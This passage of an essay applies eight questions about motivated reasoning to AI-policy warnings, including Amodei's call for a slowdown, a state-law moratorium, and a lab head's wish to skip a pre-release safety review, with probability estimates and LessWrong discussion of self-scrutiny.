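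| 8. Ends on a date or condition? | Yes, but about five years after 2030. | Roughly, after "an extra year or two". |

Amodei's call does better, mainly because he has tied it to a date and to a change in his own views. The moratorium does worst on questions 1 and 5, which suggests that competition with China wasn't the main reason for such a broad measure. But neither result shows whether the proposal is right. Congress could have had other good reasons to replace fifty sets of rules, and Amodei could be wrong about the botnet even if he has answered every question honestly.

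The comparison is also a little unfair. Amodei is one person with a long public record, whereas many companies, lobbyists and politicians supported the moratorium for different reasons. We can ask whether he accepts the downsides of his own urgency, but members of a coalition may differ on this. Some answers also depend on who fills in the table. Someone who thinks that state laws on hiring software would soon have spread to frontier models could reasonably score the moratorium more favorably on question 5. Two people who disagree about AI could fill in the table separately, then discuss the rows where their answers differ.

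### How far to trust the answers

The eight questions are untested as a set, and their sources give arguments for them but no record of success. Yudkowsky offers a thought experiment about boxes. Bostrom and Ord cite experiments in which people preferred whatever they already had. In one, about 90 per cent of students randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar declined to swap it for the other. This is evidence that the bias is common, but it doesn't show that people who fail the reversal test make worse predictions. Nobody can judge Valentine's proposal before 2028.

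The missile gap shows how these questions could lead to the wrong conclusion. The Air Force, whose forecasts were much too high, would have failed questions 1 and 4. But the Army and Navy might also have failed question 1, even though their estimates were nearly right. Compton's warning about a German bomb was wrong, though it would have done fairly well on questions 2 and 3.

A proper trial of these questions would need a complete set of old warnings and reassurances, the same set needed to calculate a base rate. Scorers who didn't know what happened next would record the answers to each question, and researchers would then compare those answers with the outcomes. Some questions may add nothing, so it would be useful to know which worked best.

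Even with good questions, a board would make many mistakes. Suppose a true warning passes each of the eight questions 80 per cent of the time and a false one 50 per cent, with each answer independent of the others. A board that accepted only warnings that passed all eight would reject nearly every false warning, but also about 83 per cent of true ones.

Counting the answers is better. If the board begins with a 20 per cent probability that a warning is true, six passes and two failures should raise it to about 40 per cent, and eight passes should raise it to 91 per cent. These figures assume that the answers are independent, which they probably aren't. A speaker might pass every question just by having a good lawyer and a month to prepare. If all eight answers reflected one thing, such as how well the speaker had prepared, eight passes would be no stronger evidence than one, and should raise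 the board's estimate only to 29 per cent.

### When people use the questions as weapons

Anyone can use a list like this to dismiss a warning they dislike. With the figures above, a true warning fails at least one question 83 per cent of the time, so a determined critic can usually find a reason to reject it. Yudkowsky saw the same danger in his own essay and ended it by saying he meant it as a caution for one's own thinking. Calling an opponent a clever arguer can also be a way to keep one's existing beliefs. He wrote that if the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the Sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

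People are also likely to question only their opponents. Suppose both sides make equally sound arguments. A listener who asks all eight questions about the other side's arguments, and none about their own side's, will find an average of 1.6 faults in each opposing argument and none in the ones they agree with. They might sincerely report that the other side's arguments kept failing the questions.

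The American Conservative asks who benefits from Amodei's plan, a question that needs the same care. The magazine allows that he may have some good intentions. The question also applies to companies that oppose a slowdown, since they would benefit from avoiding it.

A failed question is most useful for deciding what to investigate next. If the head fails question 4, the board can send somebody to look at the evidence, and if the head fails question 5, it can ask for the release schedule. The board can do either without deciding whether the head is biased. It can also put the same questions to whoever argues for keeping the review, and write down both sets of answers before discussing them.

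If we ignored everything that interested people say, we would have very little to go on. In the discussion under *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky by a LessWrong user called gRR, one reader recommended collecting arguments from people with opposing interests and then checking them. Another pointed out that a biased speaker's failures can be informative. If someone who badly wants to prove a theorem looks for a proof and can't find one, we should become less confident in the theorem. Similarly, if the head has spent months looking for evidence that the rival is close and has found only one estimate, the board has some reason to doubt that the rival is close.

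### Asking them of oneself

These questions should work best when people ask them about their own arguments, because nobody else knows as much about what they wanted beforehand. But motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning, so someone who is biased could repeatedly ask "Am I biased?" and sincerely answer no.

gRR argued that it is unrealistic to tell people not to start with a conclusion. In gRR's experience, the conclusion arrives first by intuition, and people then look for reasons and check them. The bias does most of its damage during the checking, when people stop too early if they like the answer and keep looking if they don't. Other readers replied that this is compatible with Yudkowsky's essay. A conclusion that the checking can still overturn isn't yet the bottom line. What matters is whether the checking ever does overturn it, so the head might count how often in the past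 year a review of the evidence led to a decision that the head hadn't wanted.

One reader suggested noticing a conclusion before committing to it, writing down the alternatives, and making an argument for each. Another described doing something similar with a hard personal decision. They picked an option almost at random and imagined defending it to family, friends and colleagues. After a few hours, defending it became exhausting, so they tried the other option, found it easier to defend and chose it. But they noticed that imagining friends and family pushed them toward the least embarrassing choice. The head of an organization who imagines facing the board may have the same problem, since failing after hurrying can be less embarrassing than losing because they waited.

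It is easier to guard against a motive than to detect its effects. The head's wish for an early release is obvious from the bonus and from what the head has been saying since the spring, and that is reason enough to take precautions, whether or not the wish has distorted the six-month estimate. The head can give all three estimates to somebody whose pay doesn't depend on the release date and let that person choose between them. Before seeing the answer, the head can write down how large a gap would justify keeping the review, and when any permission to skip it would end. If the head's judgement was sound, the laboratory will reach the same decision a few days later.
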